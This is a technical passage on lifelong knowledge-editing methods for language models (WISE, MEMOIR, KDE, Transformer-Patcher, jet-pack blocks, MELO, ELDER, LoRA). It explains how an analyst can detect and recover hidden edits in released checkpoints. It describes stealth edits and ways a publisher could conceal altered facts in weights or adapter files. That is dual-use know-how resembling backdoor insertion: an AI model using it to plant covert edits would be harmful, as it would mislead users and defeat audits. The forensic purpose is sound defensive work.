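| Only the copy, under the standard name | edited layer, used for every prompt | the difference, with a trusted base model |
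| Only the copy, under a new name | a damaged model, with new numbers in place of the missing matrix | the difference, with a trusted base model |

The table assumes that custom code is off and that the original matrix, where present, has its standard name.

The fourth case is the easiest to misidentify, because the names and shapes match the base model's, no router is present, and the edits work in any standard program. WISE has in effect become an overwriting editor, and a tensor diff will show one changed matrix. Unrelated prompts also go through the copy. The damage to them may be modest, because the copy was trained with the margin loss to give nearly the original output for such prompts, but Wang and colleagues did not report a test of this arrangement. In their run without the margin loss, locality was 0.72 after 1,000 edits, and a copy trained with the loss would probably do better.

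If a release omits the WISE threshold, the edits can stop working, but an analyst can still find them in the side memory. WISE sets the threshold to the lowest score seen so far, so the code has to initialize it to a very large number. If the code loads the two matrices but resets the threshold to that initial value, no prompt's score will exceed it, and the model will give the base model's answers even with the custom code running. Anyone who supplies a lower threshold can switch the edits back on.

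## MEMOIR and KDE: two side memories from 2025

WISE trains all its edits into one shared matrix, where new edits damage old ones. *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reliability of WISE's first 50 edits had dropped by 36% after 3,000 edits. Two editors from 2025 keep the extra matrix but try to prevent this damage. MEMOIR (Model Editing with Minimal Overwrite and Informed Retention) trains each edit into a limited part of the matrix. KDE (Knowledge Decoupling Editing) steers each new edit away from directions that matter to earlier ones. Both have to keep a record of past edits, which an analyst can look for in addition to the matrix.

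### MEMOIR: a matrix that starts at zero

MEMOIR attaches a second matrix, $W_m$, to the down matrix $W_0$ of one feed-forward layer. In Llama and Mistral models this is the layer in block 27, as with WISE. The new matrix has the same shape as the original, but all its entries start at zero. When an edit applies, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{out}} = W_0\,a + W_m\,(m \odot a),$$

where $a$ is the activation that enters the down matrix and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones. WISE switches from one matrix to the other, whereas MEMOIR always uses the original and sometimes adds a correction.

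Each number in the activation multiplies one column of $W_m$ (a row of the value matrix in the earlier notation). If the mask sets a number to zero, its column has no effect on the output and training can't change it. In Llama 3 8B, $W_m$ has 14,336 columns, and each mask selects 4,096 of them.

The mask comes from the prompt itself, through a procedure named TopHash:

1. MEMOIR averages the activation over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts. This removes features that are large for almost any text.
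2. It selects the 4,096 largest numbers.
3. It moves the selected positions to new ones, using a random shuffle that is the same for every prompt.

Similar prompts tend to have similar large activations, so they get similar masks. The shuffle keeps edits from piling up in the columns that the layer uses most. Without it, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.87 instead of 0.94.

MEMOIR stores the mask of every edited prompt. For a new prompt, it finds the stored mask that shares the most columns with the new prompt's mask. If the shared fraction reaches a threshold (0.4 for Llama 3 8B), the layer adds the correction using the stored mask. Otherwise, the layer uses only the original matrix.

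This invented layer has six columns, and each mask selects two. Only the first prompt is an edit. The shuffle maps positions 1–6 to columns 2, 5, 6, 1, 4 and 3, in that order.

| Prompt | Largest activations | Mask | Overlap with edit | Columns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK PM?" | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1.0 | 1 and 5 |
| "Who leads the UK government?" | 2 and 6 | 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 and 5 |
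| A question about Peru | 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 0 | none |

The paraphrase has a different mask, but it gets the columns that hold the edit.

In the real model, two random masks would share about 29% of their columns, so the threshold has to be higher than that. Llama 2 7B has only 11,008 columns, which raises the overlap between random masks to 37%. *MEMOIR* uses a threshold of 0.46 for that model.

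### KDE: a cache of directions to avoid

KDE starts from WISE's arrangement. Its editable memory is a copy of the value matrix, and its switch mechanism uses WISE's routing score and threshold. (The gate formula printed in the paper has its two cases reversed, so an analyst comparing it with a release's code should go by the description in the text.)

The new part is the knowledge cache, which relies on the fact that training on a prompt changes a layer's matrix only along the directions of that prompt's activations. If a later edit changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, and this change is orthogonal to the activation $h$ of an earlier prompt, then $h\,\Delta W = 0$ and the layer's output for the earlier prompt stays the same.

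KDE makes the first edit without restriction. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the edited prompt and collects the activations at its tokens.
2. It finds their main directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarizing a set of vectors. It adds directions to the cache until the cache accounts for 95% of the activations' squared length.
3. During the next edit, it removes the part of each training step that lies along a cached direction.

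For example, suppose the cache holds the direction (1, 0, 0) and a training step would change the matrix along (0.6, 0.8, 0). KDE reduces the step to (0, 0.8, 0). The output for an earlier prompt with activation (5, 0, 0) stays exactly the same, but the output for a paraphrase with activation (5, 1, 0) changes slightly, because the cache protects only the directions of the original wording.

KDE trains each edit both to produce the new answer and to route correctly, using a margin loss like WISE's for routing. Xu and colleagues found that these aims interfere more as edits accumulate, so in runs of 2,000 edits or more they drop the margin loss after edit 400. With 3,000 edits, this raised reliability from 0.70 to 0.89 and locality from 0.79 to 0.87. The paper gives the same scores for single-stage training, which keeps the margin loss throughout, in a run of 2,000 edits, so one of the two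 edit counts may be wrong.

### Scores, and the chance of noticing an edit

Both papers test on ZsRE questions and largely follow WISE's evaluation, which makes a rough comparison possible. Neither tests the other's editor.

| Editor | Model | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| KDE | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
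| KDE | Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| WISE | Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| WISE | Llama 3 8B | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Both editors keep far more of their edits than WISE. MEMOIR has almost no effect on unrelated answers, but KDE loses some locality. When Xu and colleagues removed KDE's cache and its restriction on training, locality after 1,000 edits rose to 0.99 and reliability fell to 0.75, both close to WISE's scores.

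KDE's lower locality makes its edits easier to notice. If 15% of unrelated answers change, the chance that 20 general questions all get the base model's answer is only about 4%. With MEMOIR after 15,000 edits, the chance is about 67%. These estimates assume that answers to an analyst's questions change as often as answers to the test questions, and that each answer changes independently.

### What the extra matrix looks like

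MEMOIR and KDE each add a matrix with the same shape as a down-projection matrix, as WISE does. An analyst can tell the editors apart by comparing the added matrix with the original matrices.

A MEMOIR matrix won't resemble any of them, because it started at zero and contains only changes. After one edit, 4,096 columns should have nonzero entries and the other 10,240 should still be exactly zero. If masks were independent, about 500 columns would still be zero after 10 edits and about 17 after 20. Real masks overlap more than random ones, so some columns may stay zero for longer. A matrix with thousands of zero columns therefore suggests at most a handful of edits, but one with no zero columns could hold 50 edits or 15,000.

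A KDE matrix starts as a copy of one block's down matrix, but KDE doesn't use WISE's random masks, so a single edit can change nearly every entry. Counting exact matches works for WISE but may find very few here. The edited copy should still be much closer to its original than to any other block's down matrix, so subtracting each block's down matrix from it and looking for the smallest difference should identify the original.

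The analyst can then rank candidate questions by routing score, as with WISE. This may produce more false alarms for KDE after a long run, because no training raises the scores of edits made after the 400th, and those edits may lower the threshold.

### Counting and separating the edits

MEMOIR needs its stored masks to route prompts, so a release with working edits should include them in some form. Each edit produces one mask, so the number of masks equals the number of edits. GRACE's keys give a less direct count because one key can cover several edits.

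An analyst can also use the masks to test guesses, by running a candidate question through the base weights, computing its mask and comparing it with all the stored ones. The exact edited prompt should give an overlap of 1. Paraphrases usually score lower but well above unrelated questions, and the plots in *MEMOIR* show three distinct groups, so the analyst needs the right subject but not the exact words. The comparison requires the shuffle and the average activation from the first step of TopHash, so the release must also contain both or allow the analyst to recreate them.

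Knowing which columns an edit used isn't enough to isolate that edit's changes. With 1,000 edits, the average column belongs to about 286 masks, so its values combine the effects of all those edits.

If an ordinary save omits the masks, the analyst may still be able to recover many answers, but only with the shuffle. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, *MEMOIR* skipped the matching step and applied each prompt's own mask. Reliability stayed at 0.94 after 1,000 edits, and generalization fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. Locality fell to 0.68, so an analyst who does the same can expect many unrelated answers to change too.

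KDE's cache is different because it is used only for making further edits, not for answering questions. A publisher who has finished editing can leave it out, and the release then has the same parts as one made with WISE. A cache in a release suggests the publisher meant to continue editing, or simply saved everything.

The cache is a poor way to count edits, because the number of directions each edit adds varies, but it may be better for separating them. Later edits avoid the cached directions, so any change along the first edit's directions should come almost entirely from the first edit. An analyst who knows where each edit's entries begin could isolate the later edits in the same way. This is an inference from the design, and the separation would be imperfect because the cache omits up to 5% of each prompt's activations, and training on answers and unrelated prompts adds other directions.

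### How the files grow

On Llama 2 7B, Xu and colleagues found that an edit added nine directions on average over 1,000 edits. Each direction has 11,008 numbers of four bytes, so the cache grows by

$$9 \times 11{,}008 \times 4 = 396{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

per edit, or about 0.4 GB after 1,000 edits. The edited matrix stays at 180 MB in the same number format, and the cache overtakes it after about 455 edits.

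This growth can't continue at the same rate. The cached directions are all at right angles to one another, so a space of 11,008 dimensions can hold at most 11,008 of them, and the first 1,000 edits already use about 9,000. A run of 5,000 edits can therefore average no more than 2.2 directions per edit, and the cache can't exceed about 485 MB. The shortage of free directions may help explain why KDE's reliability falls in long runs.

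MEMOIR's record is much smaller. In Llama 3 8B, the added matrix has 58.7 million entries and takes up 117 MB in 16-bit format, however many edits it holds. Each mask needs 14,336 bits, or 1.8 KB, so 15,000 masks could fit in 27 MB. If the program saves each bit as a 32-bit number instead, the masks take up about 860 MB.

### Larger stores and edits in existing tensors

Several 2026 editors have moved toward larger stores. Fang and colleagues tested HoReN with 50,000 edits on Llama 3.1 8B, and reliability, generalization and locality all stayed above 0.89. If every edit had its own entry, with a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, the store would take up 1.6 GB in 32-bit format. Each entry also includes the new answer, which HoReN checks when a later edit matches the same key. If the answers conflict, HoReN adds another entry and keeps the old one. An analyst with a complete copy of the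 store could therefore find both the current edits and some that newer ones have replaced.

*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) criticizes WISE, GRACE and KDE for accumulating knowledge without retiring outdated entries. *ManiEdit* objects that external memories need increasing amounts of storage and computation.

*LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces storage without dropping any edits. It stores a separate small weight update for each edit and compresses it as far as possible while the edit still passes its tests. About 80% of edits worked at the smallest size. The method used 5.2 times less storage than keeping the updates in full, and it remained effective at 50,000 edits. The evaluation supplied the right update for each question, so it doesn't measure how well a router would find it.

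No 2026 editor appears to fold a routed side memory into the base weights. Adding MEMOIR's matrix to the original would remove the extra tensor and the need for a router, but it would also apply every edit's changes to every prompt.

*EngramEdit* (2026) comes closest to needing no separate addition to the model. It works on models with a conditional memory, which stores vectors for short token sequences, and it edits those vectors. Since the memory is already part of the model, an architecture diff against the same base model should show nothing, but a tensor diff should show the changed vectors. An analyst who can work out which token sequences use those vectors may also learn which words the edits concern.

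## Transformer-Patcher and jet-pack blocks: edits as extra neurons

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) corrects a mistake by adding neurons to one of the model's feed-forward layers. The layer's ordinary arithmetic determines when those neurons activate, so the editor doesn't need the extra code that WISE, MEMOIR and KDE use to decide when to apply the added matrix.

### One neuron as router and correction

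With bias vectors included, a feed-forward layer computes

$$a = f(xK^{\top} + b), \qquad \mathrm{FF}(x) = aV + c.$$

A neuron in this layer consists of one row of $K$, one number in $b$ and one row of $V$. Transformer-Patcher freezes all the existing numbers and appends a new neuron, called a patch, with input weights $k_p$, bias $b_p$ and output weights $v_p$. The layer becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}_p(x) = \begin{bmatrix} a & a_p \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v_p \end{bmatrix} + c = \mathrm{FF}(x) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = f(x \cdot k_p + b_p).$$

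The input weights and the bias act as the router. If $x \cdot k_p + b_p$ is well below zero, the nonlinear function $f$ returns zero or nearly zero, and the layer's output is essentially unchanged. If the sum is positive, the layer adds a multiple of $v_p$, which carries the correction.

In this invented example, $k_p$ is (1, 2), $b_p$ is −4, $v_p$ is (3, 0), and $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

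| Prompt | Layer input | $x \cdot k_p + b_p$ | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK PM?" | (2, 3) | 4 | (12, 0) |
| "Who leads the UK government?" | (1, 2.5) | 2 | (6, 0) |
| A question about Peru | (3, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) |

The paraphrase gets half the correction, which may not be enough to change the answer. GRACE and WISE apply an edit fully or not at all, but a patch's effect grows with the strength of the match.

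Many models use a smoother function than ReLU, so an inactive patch still has a tiny effect. The models that Huang and colleagues edited use GELU, which gives about −0.004 for an input of −3, while Llama's SiLU gives −0.14. An analyst comparing exact probabilities with the base model's might therefore see small differences even on unrelated prompts, unlike with GRACE.

### Training a patch

Huang and colleagues put the patches in the last feed-forward layer, where no later block can cancel their effect. They add one patch per corrected example to a classifier, and one per wrong token, up to five per example, to a model that generates text. To find the wrong tokens, the editor feeds the model the correct answer and checks its prediction at each position. If the answer is "Boris Johnson" and the model already predicts "Johnson" after "Boris", only "Boris" needs a patch.

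The input weights start as the hidden state that led to the mistake, scaled so that their product with it is 1. Training then minimizes

$$\ell_p = \ell_e + \ell_a + 10\,\ell_m.$$

The edit loss $\ell_e$ trains the added neuron to produce the right answer, and the activation loss $\ell_a$ trains it to respond strongly to the mistake. The memory loss $\ell_m$ uses 40,000 hidden states saved from other examples. With GELU, it pushes the neuron's scores for these states below −3 and at least 3 below its score for the mistake.

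### Results

Huang and colleagues tested the editor by correcting real mistakes one after another, using BERT-base (110 million weights) for fact-checking and BART-base (139 million) for zsRE questions. The results for the shorter runs in the table are averages over 20 separate sets of edits.

| Task | Edits | Success | Paraphrases | Earlier edits kept | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
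| Fact-checking | about 60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fact-checking | 998 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions | about 140 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 2,308 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Questions, no memory loss | about 140 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The last column shows accuracy after editing divided by accuracy before. This ratio is a looser measure than locality, because it doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another.

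The final row shows that without the memory loss, the patches respond to so many inputs that the model keeps only 15% of its test accuracy. Even with the memory loss, a patch can affect questions it was not trained on. The unedited model made 2,766 mistakes on the full set of questions, but the editor needed only 2,308 edits because earlier patches had corrected some of the later mistakes.

Results on larger models are less consistent. Yao and colleagues found that on the CounterFact dataset, which replaces true facts with false ones, Transformer-Patcher generalized poorly on T5-XL, while on GPT-J it generalized well but had poor locality. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 8B in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025). On zsRE it scored 0.89 for reliability, 0.87 for generalization and 0.95 for locality. On CounterFact it scored 0.27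 for generalization and 0.80 for locality. An analyst asking ordinary questions would have a fair chance of noticing edits that changed unrelated answers on that scale.

The added neurons also accumulate. After the longest runs, BERT had grown by 1.4% and BART by 4.5%. In BERT, 998 new neurons widen the last layer from 3,072 to 4,070. BART's growth is roughly 4,000 neurons, which more than doubles the width of its last layer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning*, warn that added neurons can dominate the model's computation as well as slow it down. Huang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes from time to time and then removing the patches. A checkpoint saved after that would have its original shapes, with the changes in its ordinary weights.

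### A widened layer in a checkpoint

The feed-forward layers in Llama 2 7B are 11,008 wide. Adding 100 neurons to the last block makes its layer 11,108 wide. These layers are gated, so each neuron has a row in both expanding matrices and a column in the down matrix.

| Tensor in the last block | Shape in base | Shape in release | Part that stays identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gate_proj.weight` | 11,008 × 4,096 | 11,108 × 4,096 | first 11,008 rows |
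| `up_proj.weight` | 11,008 × 4,096 | 11,108 × 4,096 | first 11,008 rows |
| `down_proj.weight` | 4,096 × 11,008 | 4,096 × 11,108 | first 11,008 columns |

Llama 2's feed-forward layers have no biases, so a patch with a bias would also need a tensor that the base model lacks. The three larger matrices add about 1.2 million numbers, or 2.5 MB in 16-bit format.

The file headers alone show which layer is wider and by how many neurons. If the editor used Huang and colleagues' settings for generated text, each edit added one to five neurons, so 100 extra neurons mean 20 to 100 edits.

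A program that compares values only between tensors of equal shape will skip the three edited matrices and may report that everything else matches, so the analyst should compare the parts those matrices share with the base tensors. For the gate and up matrices, the first 90,177,536 bytes should have the same hash as the whole base tensor. The file stores the down matrix row by row, and each row now ends with 100 new numbers, so the analyst has to cut off the extra columns before hashing. The new neurons may also be somewhere other than the end, because their order doesn't affect the layer's output. Hashing each neuron's weights separately will find them.

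The configuration is a second clue. Llama's `config.json` sets one feed-forward width, `intermediate_size`, which the standard code uses for all 32 blocks. No single value fits a checkpoint with one block widened to 11,108 and the other 31 still at 11,008. Transformers raises an error by default when a weight has the wrong shape, so the release needs custom model code that allows a different width in one block. The publisher could instead widen every block to 11,108 and fill the unused places with zeros. Standard code could then load the model, provided the patches need no bias, but the architecture diff would show a changed configuration and 96 changed shapes instead of three.

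Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, avoid the growth by adding only one neuron, however many edits there are. A diffusion model generates new weights for this neuron for each question. The number of edits therefore can't be inferred from the width. The method is more complex than a patch, since a working release would have to include a text encoder, a routing network and the diffusion model.

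### Reading the patches

An analyst who has found the patches can use them to score candidate questions, by running each question once through the base model up to the last layer and computing $x \cdot k_p + b_p$ for every patch. In Huang and colleagues' tests, patches had an average activation of about 7 to 10 on the mistakes they were added to fix and at most 0.1 on random examples, so a correct guess should stand out. A patch for a later token in an answer activates at that token's position, so the analyst may need to supply the start of the answer as well as the question.

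An analyst may be able to read the corrected answer from a patch's output weights, $v_p$. In a Llama-type model, only a final normalization separates the last block from the step that scores possible next tokens, so the analyst can apply that step to $v_p$ and see which tokens it raises. Geva and colleagues found that ordinary value rows seldom match the predicted token, but a patch's output weights are large and trained to correct a single token. Huang and colleagues did not test this method, so the expectation that it would work is an inference from the patch's design. It would recover only the tokens that the model originally got wrong.

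Deleting the added rows and columns restores the base layer exactly. The analyst can then compare the two versions' answers to the highest-scoring questions.

### Why some edits affect almost nothing else

Transformer-Patcher learns from examples when to stay inactive. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a limit on how often an unrelated prompt can trigger an edit. The limit depends on how spread out the model's feature vectors are, where a feature vector is the hidden state at a prompt's last token, scaled to length one.

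Their measure is the intrinsic dimension. For the feature vectors $x$ and $y$ of two randomly chosen prompts, it is

$$n(\delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\big((x-y)\cdot y \ge \delta\big).$$

For vectors of length one, $(x-y)\cdot y$ is zero when they are identical and falls as the angle between them widens. The probability therefore measures how often the feature vectors of two random prompts point in nearly the same direction, which means within about 11 degrees with the setting that Sutton and colleagues use. Each extra unit of intrinsic dimension halves that probability. The intrinsic dimension is usually far lower than the number of entries in a feature vector.

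The limit follows in three steps:

1. If a random prompt triggers the edit with probability $P$, two independent prompts both trigger it with probability $P^2$.
2. Any prompt that triggers the edit lies in a small region of the sphere, so two such prompts must also be close to each other.
3. By the definition above, random prompts are that close with probability $2^{-(1+n)}$. So $P^2 \le 2^{-(1+n)}$, and

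$$P \le 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)}.$$

With an intrinsic dimension of 5, up to one prompt in 8 can trigger the edit, while with 15, at most one in 256 can. Edits generally worked best about halfway through the models, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. Transformer-Patcher favors the last layer instead, so an analyst should compare the shapes in every block.

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) gives a related limit for image models, for a neuron that responds to a randomly chosen direction in feature space. Such a neuron rarely triggers falsely if the space has many dimensions but the data vary mainly along a few, because a random direction will probably miss those few. An edit aimed at a real prompt lacks this advantage, because it has to separate that prompt from similar ones.

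### The jet-pack block

Sutton and colleagues designed the jet-pack block to make edits as selective as possible. It is a small feed-forward layer added after or beside an existing block:

$$J(x) = x + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_1\frac{x-\mu}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert} + b\right).$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average hidden state over a sample of general text. Subtracting it spreads out the feature vectors, which raises their intrinsic dimension. Each edit has one row in $W_1$, one number in $b$ and one column in $W_2$, which serve the same functions as the parts of a patch.

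In their largest test, Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 edits into one block, using only edits that had worked when made individually. They then tested the edited model on 10,877 other prompts from the same dataset. The perplexity ratio is the edited model's perplexity divided by the original's, so 1 means no change.

| Model | Edit success | Perplexity ratio | Other prompts triggering an edit | Theoretical limit for one edit |
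|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J 6B | 1.000 | 1.001 | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.06% | 0.48% |

None of the Wikipedia texts tested triggered an edit. These measured rates are better evidence than the theorem, which covers only one edit at a time. Its bounds for 10,000 edits add up to more than 1, so they don't limit the probability that a text triggers at least one of them.

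Sutton and colleagues did not measure generalization, since each edit is meant to change the answer to a single prompt. General questions are therefore very unlikely to reveal a jet-pack, but its tensors are easy to see. In Llama 3 8B, 1,000 edits add a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix, a 4,096 × 1,000 matrix and two short vectors, about 16 MB in 16-bit format. $W_1$ has one row per edit. Standard model code does not include the block, so a working release needs custom code.

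### The link between GRACE and Transformer-Patcher

GRACE tests the distance between a hidden state and a stored key, while a patch multiplies the hidden state by its input weights. Sutton and colleagues point out that these tests are equivalent once the vectors lie on a sphere. For a feature vector $x$ and a key $k$, both of length one,

$$\lVert x-k\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x\cdot k.$$

The distance is below a radius $\epsilon$ exactly when $x \cdot k > 1 - \epsilon^2/2$. A neuron with input weights $k$ and bias $-(1-\epsilon^2/2)$ can implement this comparison. GRACE's value then corresponds to the neuron's output weights, so the intrinsic dimension also helps predict how selective GRACE's edits will be.

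Sutton and colleagues compared the jet-pack block with GRACE in layer 18 of GPT-J. The intrinsic dimension was 16.7 for the jet-pack's feature vectors and 13.9 for GRACE's, which puts the theoretical limits on false triggers at about one prompt in 460 and one in 175, respectively. In practice, the two had similar rates of false triggers and similar perplexity ratios. The edited prompts were mostly unrelated, so GRACE never adjusted a radius. Sutton and colleagues expect many more false triggers when GRACE does adjust radii, though its locality stayed perfect in Wang and colleagues' tests.

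Because of this equivalence, an editor that works like GRACE doesn't need a visible distance test or an if-statement in its code. It can use a matrix product, a bias and a ReLU, which look like any other feed-forward layer. Extra tensors or unusual shapes are then a clearer sign of the edit than the code is. Sutton and colleagues also place such edits inside a model's existing weights, where they don't show up in an architecture diff but do show up in a tensor diff against the original model.

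## LoRA-based editors: edits in a separate adapter file

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores its changes in an adapter, which is usually distributed as a separate file. It leaves the layer's weights and shape unchanged, whereas adding neurons changes the shape. Most people use LoRA for general fine-tuning, such as making a model better at writing code, but several knowledge editors also build on it.

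### Two thin matrices

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For an input $x$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, such as 8, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts as all zeros, the adapter has no effect before training. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 without slowing the finished model.

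Take the query and value matrices of Llama 2 7B, two of the matrices in each attention part. Each is 4,096 × 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 numbers each. Adapting both matrices in all 32 blocks takes

$$32 \times 2 \times (32{,}768 + 32{,}768) = 4{,}194{,}304$$

numbers, or 8.4 MB in 16-bit format, beside a base model of about 14 GB.

The simplest LoRA editor would train one such adapter on the new answers. It would need no router, and standard software could attach it. But an ordinary adapter acts on every prompt, and each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B in *ELDER*. After 1,000 successive edits, the model gave the new answer to 11% of the edited questions, and its average score on eight general tasks had fallen from 32.1 to 5.9. Damage on that scale would be noticeable in the answers to almost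 any question. An adapter trained on one or two facts would probably do much less damage.

### MELO: one adapter divided into blocks

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this interference by giving each batch of edits its own part of the adapter, called a block. With two ranks per batch, the first batch trains columns 1 and 2 of $B$ and rows 1 and 2 of $A$, the second trains columns and rows 3 and 4, and so on.

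An index determines which block to use. It resembles GRACE's codebook, except that each key leads to a block number instead of a replacement vector. For a new prompt, MELO proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the hidden state at a layer before the first one with an adapter.
2. It finds the nearest cluster of stored keys, measured from the cluster's center.
3. If the hidden state lies within the cluster's radius, MELO finds the nearest key in the cluster and switches on that key's block.
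4. Otherwise it fills the adapter with zeros, and the base weights produce the answer.

On zsRE questions with a T5 model of 60 million weights, MELO reached an F1 score of 0.98 on the edited questions and 0.97 on held-out rephrasings, slightly ahead of GRACE. It did worse when Li and colleagues retested it on the larger Llama 2 7B, with reliability of 0.65 and generalization of 0.43. They attribute this to the hard boundaries between clusters, because a rephrased question can easily fall outside the right cluster.

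A working MELO release has to include the index and the code that searches it. The index can be larger than the adapter. For 1,000 edits to the T5 model, Yu and colleagues count about 120,000 added parameters, in ten blocks across four layers. They don't count the index's keys, which have at least 512 numbers each. One key per edit would add at least 512,000 numbers, over four times the size of the adapter.

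The index is also a better record of the edits than GRACE's codebook. MELO stores a new key even when an edit only widens an existing region, so the number of keys should be close to the number of edits. The count can fall short when edits with different answers conflict, because MELO can then shrink a cluster and remove the keys left outside it. The block trained on those edits stays in the adapter, so an analyst could switch on each block by hand and ask candidate questions, which might recover edits that the router no longer reaches.

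If someone loads MELO's full matrices as an ordinary adapter, without the index, the product $BA$ is the sum of all the blocks, so every batch of edits acts on every prompt. The model would probably give many wrong answers, including to questions unrelated to the edits. Without GRACE's keys, by contrast, a model goes back to its original answers.

### ELDER: a mixture of several LoRAs

ELDER keeps the number of adapters fixed and varies how it combines them. Li and colleagues attach four rank-8 LoRAs to one feed-forward matrix in each of six layers. A small routing matrix in each layer scores the four LoRAs for the prompt's last token, and the layer adds the two highest-scoring ones, weighted by their scores.

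Before training, ELDER assigns each edit a random set of LoRAs in every layer. Edits with the same answer get the same set. The routing matrices are then trained to select these sets, so that a rephrased question should lead to the same or nearly the same LoRAs. ELDER records each edit's set as a 24-bit code, with one bit for each LoRA and 12 bits set to 1. If a new prompt's code differs from every stored code in too many positions, the model uses only its base weights.

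After 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama 2 7B, ELDER scored 0.94 for reliability and 0.90 for generalization. GRACE's generalization in the same test was below 0.01.

The published threshold of 12 may not work as described, because two random codes also differ in 12 positions on average. With 100 random codes stored, practically any prompt's code would be closer than 12 to at least one of them, so the LoRAs would almost never switch off. Yet the edited model averaged 32.3 on general tasks, against 32.1 for the base model. Either the implementation tested differed from the description, or the LoRAs did little harm to unrelated prompts. An analyst should therefore take the threshold from the release rather than the paper.

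| | Ordinary adapter | MELO | ELDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin matrices | one pair per adapted matrix | one pair, divided into blocks | four pairs |
| Routing data | none | keys, cluster centers, radii, block numbers | routing matrices, one code per edit, a threshold |
| Routing code | none | needed | needed |
| Clue to the number of edits | none | number of keys | number of codes |

A thousand of ELDER's codes take up only 3 KB, so a publisher could write them into a Python file instead of saving them as a tensor. ELDER assigns the codes at random, so they contain no information about an edit's subject, but the number of different codes is a clue to how many different answers the edits have. The LoRAs are larger. The down matrices that Li and colleagues list, in blocks 21 to 26, would hold about 2.9 million numbers judging by their shapes, nearly twice the 1.6 million in the paper.

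### Reading an adapter's files

An ordinary LoRA release can consist of two files, `adapter_config.json` and `adapter_model.safetensors`. In an example from the documentation for PEFT, Hugging Face's standard library for adapters, the second file is 6.3 MB. The software fetches the base model separately, so the analyst has to check both the adapter and the copy of the base model it attaches to.

The configuration is a short text file. It normally gives:

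- the name of the base model
- the type of adapter
- the rank and $\alpha$, as `r` and `lora_alpha`
- the matrices that the adapter changes, under `target_modules`
- any whole layers that it replaces, under `modules_to_save`

The software reads $\alpha$ from the configuration, so doubling `lora_alpha` doubles the adapter's effect without changing any tensor. Comparing only the tensor file's hash would miss this change.

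Tensor names show where the adapter acts. For example, `base_model.model.model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj.lora_A.weight`, with shape 8 × 11,008, is the $A$ matrix of a rank-8 adapter on the down matrix in block 27 of Llama 2 7B. The analyst can compare the full list of names with `target_modules`. An adapter that acts on only a few feed-forward matrices deserves a closer look because MELO and ELDER both target such matrices, but ordinary fine-tuning can also be limited to a few. Hugging Face cautions that adapters have no generally agreed format, so another program may use different names.

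The `modules_to_save` setting lets an adapter file include full matrices as well as low-rank updates. Hugging Face describes using it to train the `lm_head`, the matrix that scores possible next tokens, alongside a LoRA. In Llama 2 7B, that matrix has 131 million numbers and takes up 262 MB in 16-bit format, about 31 times the size of the LoRA in the earlier example. A publisher could in principle list a down matrix in `modules_to_save` and ship a version edited with ROME. The base model's files would all match the original, but the software would use the replacement. An analyst can find such replacements by looking for tensors without `lora_A` or `lora_B` in their names, then subtract the corresponding base model matrix from each.

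### How common adapters are

The presence of an adapter is very weak evidence that someone edited a fact, because adapters are common. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 10,000 adapters on Hugging Face by January 2024, and *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) put the number of LoRAs in the hundreds of thousands. The 2026 paper collected 958 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone, after excluding those with no license information, unusual settings or faulty weights.

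Released models are often poorly documented. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) counted over 1.5 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face. More than half had no model card (the page that describes a model), and fewer than 30% named their parent model.

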